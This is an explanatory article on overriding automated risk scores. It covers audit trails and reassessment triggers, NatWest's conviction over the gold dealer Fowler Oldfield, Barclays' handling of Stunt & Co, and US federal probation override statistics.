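# Overriding automated risk scores: documented reasons, downward changes and reassessment triggers

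## What it means to override a risk score

A risk score is a number that a model or a scored questionnaire produces from facts about a person, a customer or an AI system. Organisations sort scores into bands such as low, medium and high, and the band, or risk level, determines what safeguards or scrutiny follow. Most organisations also let a person replace the level the system assigned, and this decision is called an override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on financial risk, describes overrides as a regular feature of credit scoring.

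Courts, child protection agencies and police forces now have to decide whether to override risk scores for people. Several governments face the same choice about AI systems, because they score the ones their own departments want to use. A defendant has little control over the scoring, but the team that wants to launch an AI system often supplies the answers used to score it.

### From facts to consequence

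In an invented example, a city housing office wants a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears. The office fills in a questionnaire on who will use the chatbot, on what subjects, and how easily a tenant can reach a human instead. Those answers are the facts, and they add up to a score of 68 out of 100. The city's threshold for "high" is 60, so the risk level is high. The consequence is that an outside firm must test the chatbot before launch and a member of staff must read a sample of conversations every week.

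The head of the office thinks that "high" is wrong because the chatbot holds no personal data. It repeats information from the city's public web pages and cannot look up anyone's account. Every answer on the form is true and the arithmetic is right, but the questionnaire has no question about this, so the score leaves out a relevant fact. Lowering the level to medium for that reason is an override in the strict sense.

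Some changes that would get the chatbot lighter treatment are not overrides. If the office had typed 40,000 tenants where the true figure was 4,000, it should correct the input and run the questionnaire again. The system then produces a new level by its own rules, and nobody's judgement has replaced the result. The distinction is less clear in banking. Guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces, cover overrides of a rating's inputs as well as its outputs. A banker who replaces a true figure because it seems unrepresentative is therefore overriding, even though the rest of the calculation runs as usual. A workable test is whether a second person could check the new value against a document. If not, the change rests on judgement and needs the same approval as an override, since otherwise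 people could avoid the override rules by calling the change a correction.

Moving the threshold is a decision about every case. If the city raised its line from 60 to 70, the chatbot would become medium, along with every other system that scored in the sixties. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes software that lets the user state how much worse one kind of error is than the other, then finds the best threshold for the whole dataset.

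Accepting a risk, by contrast, does not change the risk level. The city might agree that the chatbot is high risk, decide that it cannot afford the outside test, and launch it anyway on the authority of a named official.

The software company GitLab must distinguish between these situations to serve the US government. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, expects companies to repair security flaws within set times, and GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* has a separate form for each kind of exception. When a scanner reports a flaw that doesn't exist, staff file a false positive. When the flaw is real but other protections make it less dangerous than its severity score suggests, they file a risk adjustment, in effect a downward override. When a repair would break the service, they file an operational requirement and leave the flaw in place.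 GitLab's security staff review each request, followed by its compliance staff, but GitLab may not accept the risk on its own authority, and a federal official makes the final decision.

A downward override can allow a risk acceptance that the original rating would have ruled out. FedRAMP does not approve an operational requirement for a flaw rated high, but a company can first lower the rating through a risk adjustment and then apply. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) requires companies to use the published severity score, where one exists, as the original risk rating, which helps later readers see where the rating started.

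### Directions and grounds

A downward override lowers the risk level, which usually removes safeguards or scrutiny, and an upward override raises it. Credit scoring uses different terms, which are easy to misread because a high credit score means low risk. In the Open Risk Manual, a "low-side override" accepts an applicant the system would have rejected, so it is a downward override. A "high-side override" rejects an applicant the system would have accepted.

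Overrides also differ in their grounds. A policy override follows a written rule that requires or allows it for a named class of cases. For example, a rule might rate any chatbot meant for children as high risk, whatever its score. A discretionary override rests on the assessor's judgement of the individual case, as in the housing office. A policy override is easy to audit because the reviewer only has to check that the case belongs to the class. For a discretionary override, the reviewer has to weigh the rationale, meaning the recorded reason and the evidence it relies on.

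EU banking law regulates both. Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, quoted on an EBA question-and-answer page, requires banks to document when human judgement may override a rating and who approves the override. Banks must then analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including the results of each person who overrides. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, gives lenders similar advice in *Model Management Best Practices*. It advises them to give every override a reason code and to drop codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Its rule of thumb is that loans approved by staff against the score should perform no worse than the loans just above the cutoff.

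A lender can make that comparison only for applicants it approves, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of these applicants and watch the results. Such an experiment would be much harder to defend in most public settings.

Frequent overrides may also mean that the model is flawed. Under the EBA guidelines, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model. *Input and Output Overrides*, a rule of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model if staff override its inputs or outputs often and materially.

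### How much evidence a lower level needs

Suppose an assessor must choose between keeping a case at high and lowering it, and let p be the probability that the case really is high risk. If the assessor lowers the level and the case is high risk, the organisation misses a danger. If the assessor keeps the level and the case is harmless, the organisation has raised a false alarm. Set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a miss at k, so that k states how many times worse a miss is. The expected costs are then:

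- lowering the level: p × k
- keeping it high: (1 − p) × 1

Lowering the score has the smaller expected loss when pk < 1 − p, or equivalently when p < 1/(1 + k). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the general form of this threshold, which is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative, and credits it to Elkan.

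| k (cost of a miss relative to a false alarm) | Lower the level only if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The same threshold requires much more certainty to lower a risk level than to raise it. With k at 20, the housing office may lower its chatbot's level only if it is more than 95% sure that the chatbot is not high risk, while anyone who wants to raise the level need only show that the chance of high risk exceeds 4.8%.

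The higher a system's initial probability of being high risk, the stronger the new evidence must be to justify lowering its rating. Suppose 30% of the systems that score in the sixties turn out to be high risk. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43, while the line at k = 20 corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, or 0.05. To bring the odds down to that line, a new fact must be about 8.6 times as likely in a harmless system as in a dangerous one. "Holds no personal data" may not be that strong. For a case that starts at 5%, almost any favourable fact would be enough.

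The person who asks for a lower risk level often gains from it, through a saved expense or a retained customer, and also chooses which facts to present. That is a reason to require checkable evidence and a second approver, rather than a different formula. An opponent of strict rules on lowering levels can fairly argue that if the city already considered the harm from a missed risk when it set the threshold at 60, requiring extra proof counts that harm twice. This is right as arithmetic, but it overlooks the requester's influence over what evidence the assessor sees.

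The formula also needs a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that such a threshold requires calibrated estimates, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and that scores which only rank cases are not enough. The chatbot's 68 points rank it above a system with 50 points, but they are not a 68% probability.

The value of k is a judgement about harm, and it differs by setting. *The What-If Tool* gives the example of medical screening, where a false alarm about cancer may be better than a missed case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that k can also differ between cases in the same setting, so each case has its own threshold. A false high can do grave harm too. A court may jail a defendant who would have come back for trial, and a child protection agency may investigate a family that did nothing wrong. If a false high is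 four times as bad as a miss, k is 0.25, and a downward override is right even at a 75% chance of high risk. Anyone who proposes a rule against downward overrides is making a claim about k and should state it.

### What the record must hold

Nobody can judge an override afterwards without a lasting record of it. The British bank NatWest, for example, lost the record of a change to one customer's rating. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who changed what, when, from which value to which, and why, and later edits cannot erase it. Drug regulation has well-developed legal definitions of audit trails because a factory that quietly alters a test result can hurt patients. The same controls suit risk levels, which are also stored values, although the rules were not written for risk scores.

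The American definition is in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 11.10(e), which eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* gives in full. Firms must use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. The paragraph does not require firms to give a reason for the change. McDowall (2014), in *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails*, explains that some American requirements are in the underlying rules for particular kinds of record. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, says many firms do not meet even the requirements of 11.10(e), and criticises the habit of logging who changed what, adding a timestamp and treating that as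 enough.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) that deals with computer systems, states that firms should document the reason for any change or deletion of relevant data. It is less strict about the audit trail, which firms need only consider building "based on a risk assessment". The Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quotes stricter wording from international rules for laboratories: "Reason for changes must be given."

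Annex 11 is under revision. The Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates, consulted on a new draft from July to October 2025. The final text is targeted for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA: New Plans for the EU GMP Guide*. The work was still in progress on 25 November 2026, according to *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* (Wendel, Kurz and colleagues, 2026). The consultation draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is far more specific than the 2011 text. Under the draft, the audit trail should record the user and their role, the old and new values, and the date, time and time zone. The software should prompt users for a reason when they make a change.

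An override record needs these fields and a few more, because a reviewer will also want the evidence and the approver's name. For the invented chatbot, the record might read as follows.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Tenant chatbot, version 1.0 |
| Score and its source | 68 points, questionnaire version 3 |
| Old and new level | High, medium |
| Proposed by | Head of the housing office |
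| Approved by | City risk officer |
| Date and time | 4 March 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Reason | Holds no personal data and cannot reach tenants' accounts |
| Evidence | IT department's list of data connections, 2 March 2026 |
| Facts the approval depends on | Personal data: none. Connected databases: none |
| Next review | 4 March 2027 |

The PIC/S draft requires people who were not directly involved in the work to review the records and check the reasons for changes. It also requires data that they can search and sort. Sorting can reveal patterns that a reviewer would miss by reading one record at a time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to propose risk levels for production incidents, and quality staff approved each proposal,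 all of which looked reasonable. When reviewers grouped a few months of results by site, they saw that incidents at one packaging site had never been scored above medium, though some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and scored incidents low or medium when it did not find words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible.

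Even a complete record is worth little if somebody can rewrite it. In append-only storage, users can add entries but cannot change or delete them, so they correct a mistake by adding a later entry, and the mistake stays visible. The PIC/S draft would bar every user from editing the audit trail. Only an administrator with no part in the work could switch it off, and doing so should create an entry.

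That still leaves an administrator who can reach the underlying files. A hash chain makes tampering at that level visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, in such a way that changing a single character gives a different code and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. In a chain, each code covers both the new entry and the code before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
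h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If somebody later changes "high" to "medium" in entry 1, its code no longer equals h₁. Replacing h₁ makes h₂ wrong, replacing h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. A forger with full control could recompute the whole chain, so the organisation should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider, such as an auditor, whose copy won't match the forged chain. The PIC/S draft applies the idea to a single link. When a person signs an electronic record on paper, the firm can print the record's hash on the signature page. A hash can't show that an entry was false when written, or that an override was never logged.

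### Tying the sign-off to the facts

A sign-off is the recorded approval of a risk level by someone with authority to give it. Under the PIC/S draft, a signed record must either resist modification or clearly appear as unsigned once somebody changes it. This protects the approval against edits to the record, but not against changes to the system being rated. In the invented housing office case, a developer connects the chatbot to the office's customer records in September so that tenants can ask about their own balance. Nobody edits the override record and every hash still matches, but the reason for the medium level no longer applies.

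The remedy is for the software to store, with each sign-off, the facts the decision depends on, in this case no personal data and no connected databases. The software then compares these facts with an up-to-date source, such as the IT department's list of connections. When the list shows a link to the customer records, the software suspends the sign-off, returns the chatbot's risk level to high and alerts the risk officer, who can approve medium again on new grounds or leave the level at high. A change in the facts that forces such a decision is called a reassessment trigger, as is a fixed review date.

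The snapshot detects what FedRAMP calls "drift", meaning changes that move a system away from its intended and assessed state. Catching a change before it happens is better still. FedRAMP's playbook has cloud companies analyse the security impact of a change before they make it, and gives the federal official the power to approve requests for significant changes. Bhandari's client adopted a similar rule after its discovery, and now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. In the housing office, the time to reopen the rating was when the developer requested access to the customer records, before any tenant's data was at stake.

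Choosing which facts to monitor is the hard part. If the list is too short, it can miss the decisive change, but too long a list means that every software update suspends something and staff learn to approve without reading. At a minimum, the list has to include any fact that somebody gave as a reason for the lower level. The next facts to consider are the answers that produced the score. Several small changes may still add up without any of them reaching a trigger, so a review date is worth keeping even where software monitors the facts. Under the PIC/S draft, periodic reviews of computer systems assess the combined effect of multiple changes.

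All of this takes staff time, and a procedure can require more than an organisation has. GitLab found processing risk adjustments for other vendors' components such a strain that it has told staff not to submit them for Red Hat components until it can automate the process.

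## A bank customer wrongly rated low risk: NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

In October 2021 National Westminster Bank (NatWest), a large British high-street bank, pleaded guilty to three offences under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007. All three concerned one customer, a Bradford gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield, which paid about £365 million into its accounts over five years, some £264 million of it in cash. Although NatWest's parent group approved £700 million of spending on anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015, the bank's records showed the customer as low or medium risk for more than two of the five years, when it should have been rated high risk throughout.

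The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, prosecuted NatWest. The FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, is more than a hundred pages long and records each change in the risk level.

### From high to low without a decision

When Fowler Oldfield applied for an account in 2011, the NatWest unit that handled high-risk sectors turned it down. The relationship manager, the banker who would look after the customer, tried again with more information. He described a business that bought gold for cash and sold it the same day for electronic payment, with expected sales of £15 million a year, and wrote that the bank would "not handle any cash for this business". The unit approved the application, and the account opened in November 2011 with a high risk level. This was in line with bank policy, which named "cash for gold" operations as an example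 of high risk.

The high risk level meant the bank had to review the customer at least once a year. The unit had also asked for a check after six months. NatWest has found no evidence of that check, and it did not carry out the first annual review, due in November 2012, or any later one. Staff also had to start an event-driven review when a change in the customer's circumstances might alter its risk. An analyst completed one on 7 November 2013, after the manager reported two directors as new, although they had joined in 2011 and 2012. The risk level stayed at high.

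A month later, on 7 December 2013, Fowler Oldfield's risk level went from high to low. The bank ran two clean-up projects on its corporate customers that year. One gave customers more detailed industry codes, and at some point Fowler Oldfield's code changed from "precious metals" to the incorrect "wholesale of metals and metal ores". The other recalculated every customer's risk level from stored data such as industry, trading activity and country. The new code, combined with low-risk answers such as the company's location, may have lowered the score, but the bank cannot say definitively how the change happened.

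The low rating was not an override, because no one chose it specifically for this customer. Six months earlier, the FCA had sent the group findings from a supervisory review, including a concern that the division's new rating process considered only trading activity or industry sector in the vast majority of cases. With so few inputs, one wrong code can be enough to give a customer the wrong rating.

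NatWest's relationship managers could raise a customer's risk level without anyone's approval but could not lower it. That rule is sensible for managers, but it did not cover Fowler Oldfield's fall to low, which came from a recalculation. The bank has since introduced a monthly report meant to ensure that an event-driven review follows whenever a customer's risk level is lowered from high. This is a better control than a rule about overrides alone because it applies regardless of who or what lowered the level.

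The lower risk rating may also have removed Fowler Oldfield from a review of high-risk customers. The bank was then working through those customers' files to fill gaps in them, and had not reached the company's file by December.

### The rise to medium

The timing was very bad because the pattern of payments reversed in November 2013. From January 2012 to early that month, the account had mostly received electronic payments and paid out cash, and Fowler Oldfield had deposited only about £170,000 in notes. The account then began to receive mostly cash and pay out electronically.

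| Month | Cash deposited | Risk level at month's end |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | £148,760 | High |
| December 2013 | £395,500 | Low |
| January 2014 | £700,868 | Low |
| February 2014 | £1,219,264 | Low |
| March 2014 | £936,969 | Low |
| April 2014 | £1,872,644 | Medium |
| May 2014 | £2,168,068 | Medium |
| June 2014 | £2,353,156 | Medium |

That is almost £9.8 million in eight months, and the June figure is nearly sixteen times the November one.

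On 17 April 2014 the relationship manager used a discretionary override to change the risk level to medium. His one-sentence rationale said that the cash activity was not disproportionate, though "very high due to the nature of the business", and added, "I feel a Medium Risk categorisation is more reflective on this file."

The only fact in that sentence is the very high level of cash. Bank policy listed high cash turnover as an indicator of high risk, so this fact supported a high rating. The manager gave no amounts and cited no document or other evidence that a second person could check. He also did not mention that the company had switched from withdrawing cash to depositing it, or that the bank had rated it high risk until December. On the same day, he began an updated form about the customer and repeated the previous October's description of its business model, although about £4.5 million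 in cash had come in since then. He never completed or signed the form, and by August 2016 it was no longer in the database.

The change to medium counted as an upward override, so it needed no approval. But medium was one step below high, the last level a reviewer had confirmed for this customer. The bank's rule compared the new level only with the one currently on the system. If it had used the last confirmed level instead, the manager would have needed a second signature. Policy also required a separate team to review a customer whose level had gone up, but no such review followed in 2014. The increase may even have done some harm, because a level that a banker has recently set by hand looks more considered than one left over from a data project.

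A second signature would also have been useful because even an honest banker can be the wrong person to judge a valued client alone. By 2014 Fowler Oldfield was NatWest's most lucrative client in the Bradford region, bringing in more than twice the fees of the next most lucrative. The bank's internal investigation found no evidence that the manager knew of any crime. The bank dismissed him in 2018 over an unauthorised lending arrangement and for telling the customer about its early warning signs for credit trouble.

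Fowler Oldfield's risk level stayed at medium for almost two years. The manager raised it to high on 3 March 2016, when the company's application for a letter of credit led to another event-driven review.

### Twenty-one warnings and one explanation

Between November 2012 and June 2016, NatWest staff filed 11 internal reports of suspicious activity on the account. The bank's monitoring software produced another 10 alerts from March 2014. Workers at a cash centre in Tyne and Wear noticed large quantities of musty-smelling Scottish banknotes from a company in Bradford. In Walsall, people making deposits at times brought in thousands of pounds in black bin liners, which sometimes broke under the weight, and the cash filled two floor-to-ceiling safes. NatWest nevertheless filed no suspicious activity report about Fowler Oldfield itself until it learned of a police investigation in June 2016.

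Until February 2015 the investigators who handled these warnings could not open the database holding the customer's risk level and expected activity. They could ask the relationship manager for the documents, but did not record doing so. In that period they dealt with five staff reports and four automated alerts, while more than £33 million in cash came in. The lack of access was not the only problem. After February 2015 the investigators could look up the risk level, but none of their notes on Fowler Oldfield questioned it. Many of them were new to the work, and some said that targets for closing cases left too little time for each one.

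The investigators relied on the manager instead. On 28 April 2014, eleven days after he set the level to medium, he told an investigator that the company's activity had "pretty much been consistent throughout" and that the cash was in line with expectations, and the investigator did not challenge this. On 30 June the manager wrote in the bank's credit system that the direction of the business "has changed significantly from the original model". The investigators had no access to that system at the time, and the entry did not lead to a review.

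The FCA and the bank list how investigators closed each warning. A selection shows how far one person's assurances travelled.

| Warning | Concern | Main ground for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014, software | Large cash deposits | A colleague had looked into the staff report below |
| April 2014, staff | Scottish notes, round sums | The manager's email of 28 April, which he forwarded |
| May 2014, software | Large cash deposits | No change since the last investigation, when the manager had no concerns |
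| December 2014, staff | £25,000 in Scottish notes | The manager's earlier assurances |
| March 2015, staff | Scottish notes | The manager's answers from 2014 |
| June 2015, staff | A large deposit in £50 notes | The same answers, in a nearly identical note |
| September 2015, staff | Rising cash, reported by the manager's own assistant | The manager's comfort with the account |
| June 2016, staff | Large daily deposits, Scottish notes | The manager's earlier assurances |

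Investigators contacted him in only six of 21 investigations, and in many of the others they reused what he had said before. Sometimes the new warning contradicted the old answer. In October 2014 he had attributed the Scottish notes to the independence referendum and said their number had since fallen dramatically. The March 2015 report was about Scottish notes that were still arriving, but the investigator closed it by referring to the case that contained the earlier explanation.

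Factual errors went uncorrected in the same way. In August 2015 an investigator wrote that cash was a small proportion of the company's turnover, when it had made up 82% over the previous year. The same claim appears in the note on the last staff report, which an investigator closed on 23 June 2016, the day the bank agreed to help the police. At that time, cash made up 97.6% of the year's deposits. Part of the cause was the software, which recorded cash delivered to the bank's cash centres as cheques. This affected more than £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's money.

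The ten closures looked like separate findings in the file, but they all rested on one man's word and together were no stronger as evidence than his word alone. The judge noted in *Sentencing Remarks of Mrs Justice Cockerill* (Cockerill, 2021) that the monitoring algorithm learned from experience, so each alert that investigators dismissed made later ones less likely. The bank had no control that counted how often staff had discounted suspicions about the same customer. In September 2014, a manager in its financial intelligence unit considered the evidence as a whole. She wrote that the relationship manager's explanations filled her with "grave concern" and that there was enough suspicion to report the company. The analyst who decided the next case never saw her assessment.

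NatWest's reviewers later disagreed about what had gone wrong. The deputy head of its reporting function found it "inconceivable" that no one had made a report to the authorities. Another senior reviewer concluded in May 2017 that no further action was needed on accountability, partly because the investigators had followed the written process, which required them to examine only the period since the last alert. Both can be right, which is worse for the bank because it means staff could follow the procedure and still miss a customer like this. NatWest now escalates repeated decisions not to report the same account.

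### The sentence, and how much the risk level mattered

Cockerill sentenced the bank on 13 December 2021, in the first criminal conviction of a bank under the 2007 regulations. The three offences were failures to monitor the customer continuously, to match the monitoring to the risk, and to apply the enhanced monitoring that a high-risk customer requires. They are strict liability offences, and no one suggested that the bank had meant to break the law. She reached the fine in these steps:

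- Fowler Oldfield paid in £287.8 million during the period of the offences.
- A 40% reduction, because failing to monitor is not the same as laundering money, leaves £172.7 million.
- A multiplier of 200% for medium culpability gives £345.4 million.
- An increase of 15%, mainly for punishment and deterrence, gives £397.2 million.
- A reduction of one third for the guilty plea leaves £264.8 million.

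The exact fine was £264,772,619.95. The bank also had to give up £460,047.04 and pay the FCA's costs of about £4.3 million. Its lawyer argued such a sum was disproportionate for inadequate monitoring of a single customer. The judge answered that the bank, though not complicit, was "functionally vital" to the laundering. NatWest (2021) said it deeply regretted the failure, and that the FCA would take no action against any current or former employee unless new evidence appeared.

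Cockerill called the change in Fowler Oldfield's risk rating from high to low one of the key failings in the case, but a high rating might not have stopped the deposits. The company was rated high risk in November 2012, yet its annual review did not take place. Until spring 2016, the monitoring software applied no special rules to high-risk customers. After the rating returned to high in March 2016, the reviewer confirmed it but does not appear to have examined any transactions, and the company kept depositing cash. Between January and September 2016, it paid in over £131 million through the bank's courier service alone.

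The mistaken low-risk rating removed safeguards, several of which were not working anyway. A high rating would still have kept Fowler Oldfield among the files due for repair in 2014 and given investigators a reason for doubt once they could see the rating, though no one can say whether that would have been enough.

### Barclays and Stunt & Co

Between July 2015 and August 2016, Fowler Oldfield sent £46.8 million in 561 electronic payments to Stunt & Co, a gold company that banked with Barclays. In July 2025 the FCA fined Barclays £39.3 million over its handling of Stunt & Co. Barclays received so much news about this customer that the case is a good test of whether such news leads a bank to reassess a customer.

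According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Barclays rated Stunt & Co low risk when it opened the account in January 2015, and did not record why. As at NatWest, the industry code was wrong. Barclays chose a code for retail jewellery, although the company had described its business as gold refining and trading. Even that code should have made staff consider closer checks, because Barclays' policy treated jewellers as higher risk.

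In October 2015 Stunt & Co told Barclays about a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield. Press reports about the wealth of Stunt & Co's owner, James Stunt, led the bank to start a special review in January 2016. During that review the banker responsible for the account wrote that the risk of criminal money "must be considered medium". He thought other factors reduced the risk but had not obtained evidence of them, and the company's risk rating stayed at low.

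In August 2016 Barclays received court orders for information about the company's accounts, and a law enforcement request that named Stunt & Co as one of the main recipients of money from a suspected launderer. Police raided the offices of both companies in September, and a court froze Stunt & Co's accounts in August 2018. None of this changed the risk level. It rose only once, to medium, from March 2019 to May 2020, because of a higher product score for the company's US dollar account. Barclays' scoring tool calculated a new total every month, but this did little to reassess the customer's risk because police raids and court orders did not affect the result.

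In March 2025 a court convicted two directors of Fowler Oldfield of money laundering. On the same day it acquitted James Stunt, on the basis that he did not know or suspect that the money was criminal. The FCA considers that the £46.8 million was the proceeds of crime. Neither that view nor the question of whether Barclays should have raised the risk level in 2016 depends on Stunt's guilt.

From January 2017, Barclays' rules required staff to consider a review after a court order linked to financial crime or information from the police, and any review had to reconsider the customer's risk level. The bank had already responded to the news by opening an investigation into Stunt & Co in September 2016. But the intelligence team that held the law enforcement request did not pass it on to the investigators, although the request allowed the bank to share relevant information internally. The investigators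 finished in March 2017 and recommended no further action. The low rating also made a correction less likely, because low-risk customers did not need annual reviews, and Barclays held none for Stunt & Co in 2018 or 2019.

The FCA's announcement of charges against NatWest in March 2021 finally prompted Barclays to begin a full examination of its own exposure to Fowler Oldfield. Barclays reported its findings to the regulator that June.

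The two cases differ in law. Burroughes (2025), in *UK Regulator Fines Barclays For Poor Handling Of Financial Crime Risks*, quotes a Barclays spokesperson pointing out that the FCA had found no breach of the money laundering regulations. The regulator found that Barclays had breached the general duty to conduct business with skill, care and diligence. When it announced this fine and a smaller one over a different client, the FCA (2025) said that Barclays was continuing to invest in a programme to improve its controls.

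### What banking rules require

The most damaging weakness at NatWest was that it relied too heavily on relationship managers when it looked into suspicious activity. The FCA's guide to financial crime, which is British guidance, already warned banks against this, but NatWest's policies did not address it. The European rules on overrides are stricter about the override itself, but they concern credit ratings. NatWest's credit system also gave Fowler Oldfield a risk rating, which took no account of financial crime.

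The UAE central bank (CBUAE) rule applies to all types of models, so it would also cover a customer's money-laundering score. Banks must limit how often staff override a model and by how much. Each override needs a documented justification and approval at the right level of authority. The risk management function must review any override from a business line before it takes effect. The people who build and validate the model must find out why staff override it, and the bank must report the overrides up to its board.

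Under this rule, someone in risk management would have read the NatWest manager's one-sentence rationale before the risk level became medium, and might have asked why a business with very high cash turnover was not rated high risk. But the CBUAE also forbids banks to ignore the output of an approved model. From December 2013 the output for Fowler Oldfield was low, so a manager who wanted to raise it would have needed permission. Making all overrides equally difficult also slows down staff who notice that a low rating is wrong.

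The rule's test for a bad model has a similar gap. Frequent, material overrides are a reasonable sign that a model is unfit for its purpose, but a model with few overrides may also be unfit. For four months nobody at NatWest overrode a risk level that was plainly wrong, so a count of overrides would not have revealed the error. To find out whether a low count means a good model, a bank has to check a sample of the levels that nobody changed.

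### The override that outlives its facts

Banks often buy the software that stores these risk levels, and its settings can matter as much as the written policy. KYC360's guide *Risk Override* describes one such product, which lets each client configure the list of reasons for an override, requires a justification, and records the user and the time. Users can lower a customer's rating from high to low, with no limit on the number of overrides.

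Another supplier, Salv, has software that keeps similar records. Users choose a reason, add a comment, and can raise or lower the risk level, unless they have one restricted role. A dashboard shows compliance managers how many customers have an override, along with the comments and who made each change. This is a far better audit trail than NatWest could produce for December 2013.

A manual override can cause difficulty later because changes in the calculated risk do not affect it, according to Salv's help page *Enabling Manual risk level override*. In the page's example, a user lowers a customer from medium to low. New data then raise the calculated risk from medium to high, but the final level stays at low until somebody ends the override. The user approved a gap of one step, but it has grown to two without anyone's approval.

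The same setting can also stop a rating from rising further after a cautious override. If a banker raises a customer from low to medium, as the NatWest manager did, and the system later calculates high, the customer stays at medium and gets less scrutiny than if nobody had intervened.

The NatWest case is a good argument for letting some overrides persist. If a reviewer at the bank had manually set Fowler Oldfield's rating to high, in software that worked like Salv's, the faulty recalculation of December 2013 could not have lowered it. A rule could keep this protection without making the override a ceiling. If the calculated level rises above its level at the time of the override, the software applies the new calculated level or the override, whichever is higher. Otherwise the override stands.

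| Override | Calculated level later becomes | Final level in Salv | Final level under the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium lowered to low | High | Low | High |
| Low raised to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Medium raised to high | Low | High | High |

Staff will sometimes have to approve the same override again, because a score can rise due to something the assessor has already considered and dismissed. Each repeat approval takes a few minutes and is needed only when the customer moves into a higher band. Tying the sign-off to the facts behind it would avoid some of the repetition.

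Neither version would have caught Fowler Oldfield unless the cash deposits affected the calculated risk level. The 2013 recalculation drew mostly on stored details such as industry and country, which stayed the same while the deposits multiplied. The bank would have needed a trigger that compared incoming cash with the amount it expected, but it had never recorded an expected amount. The form the manager completed in October 2013, a few weeks before the large deposits began, gave no figure for the company's future cash deposits.

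## Probation officers and bail judges in the United States: do overrides improve prediction?

To find out whether overrides usually make risk levels more accurate, researchers have to follow thousands of people whose level an assessor has changed and check whether the old or new level better predicted what they did. American courts and probation offices have the data for this because they can look up new arrests and missed hearings.

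### The federal rule and how officers used it

US federal probation officers supervise people who have left federal prison or received probation instead of a prison sentence. They score each person with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 predictors covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. A total of 0 to 5 points puts a person at the low risk level, 6 to 9 at low/moderate, 10 to 12 at moderate and 13 to 18 at high. A higher level means more contact with the officer.

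Federal policy lets officers override the risk level in either direction but expects overrides to be rare. Officers can use a policy override for people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For any other reason, they need a discretionary override and must write a comprehensive justification. A supervisor must review and approve every override, whereas NatWest let its managers raise a customer's level on their own.

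*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people from all 94 federal districts whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%). Of these overrides, 12,321 fell under the policy on sex offences, 1,931 fell under the other policies, and 13,228 were discretionary.

Nearly all of them raised the level. The number that lowered it follows from the percentages that Cohen and colleagues give for each starting level:

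- low/moderate: 1.4% of 9,452 overrides, or about 132
- moderate: 1.7% of 5,229 overrides, or about 89
- high: all 33 overrides

That makes about 254 downward overrides, or 0.9% of all overrides. Officers lowered the risk level of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people who scored high, and raised it for nearly one in six of the 82,000 who scored low. Almost half of the low-scoring people they raised went straight to the top level.

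### What happened to the predictions

A common measure of how well a risk tool ranks people is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest was given a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counted as half. A tool that always ranks such pairs correctly has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the AUC for the people with overrides, first using their original risk levels and then the new ones. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, excluding arrests for breaking the rules of supervision.

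| Type of override | AUC of original levels | AUC of new levels |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Policy, sex offences | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The overall fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 is large, but much of it comes from ties. Officers placed 93% of the people in the sex offence group at the high level, and when almost everyone has the same level, the AUC has to be close to 0.5. That result reflects the policy, which discarded the score's information about differences within the group. Discretionary overrides are a fairer test of officers' judgement. Their AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63, but it still fell even though each of these overrides required a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

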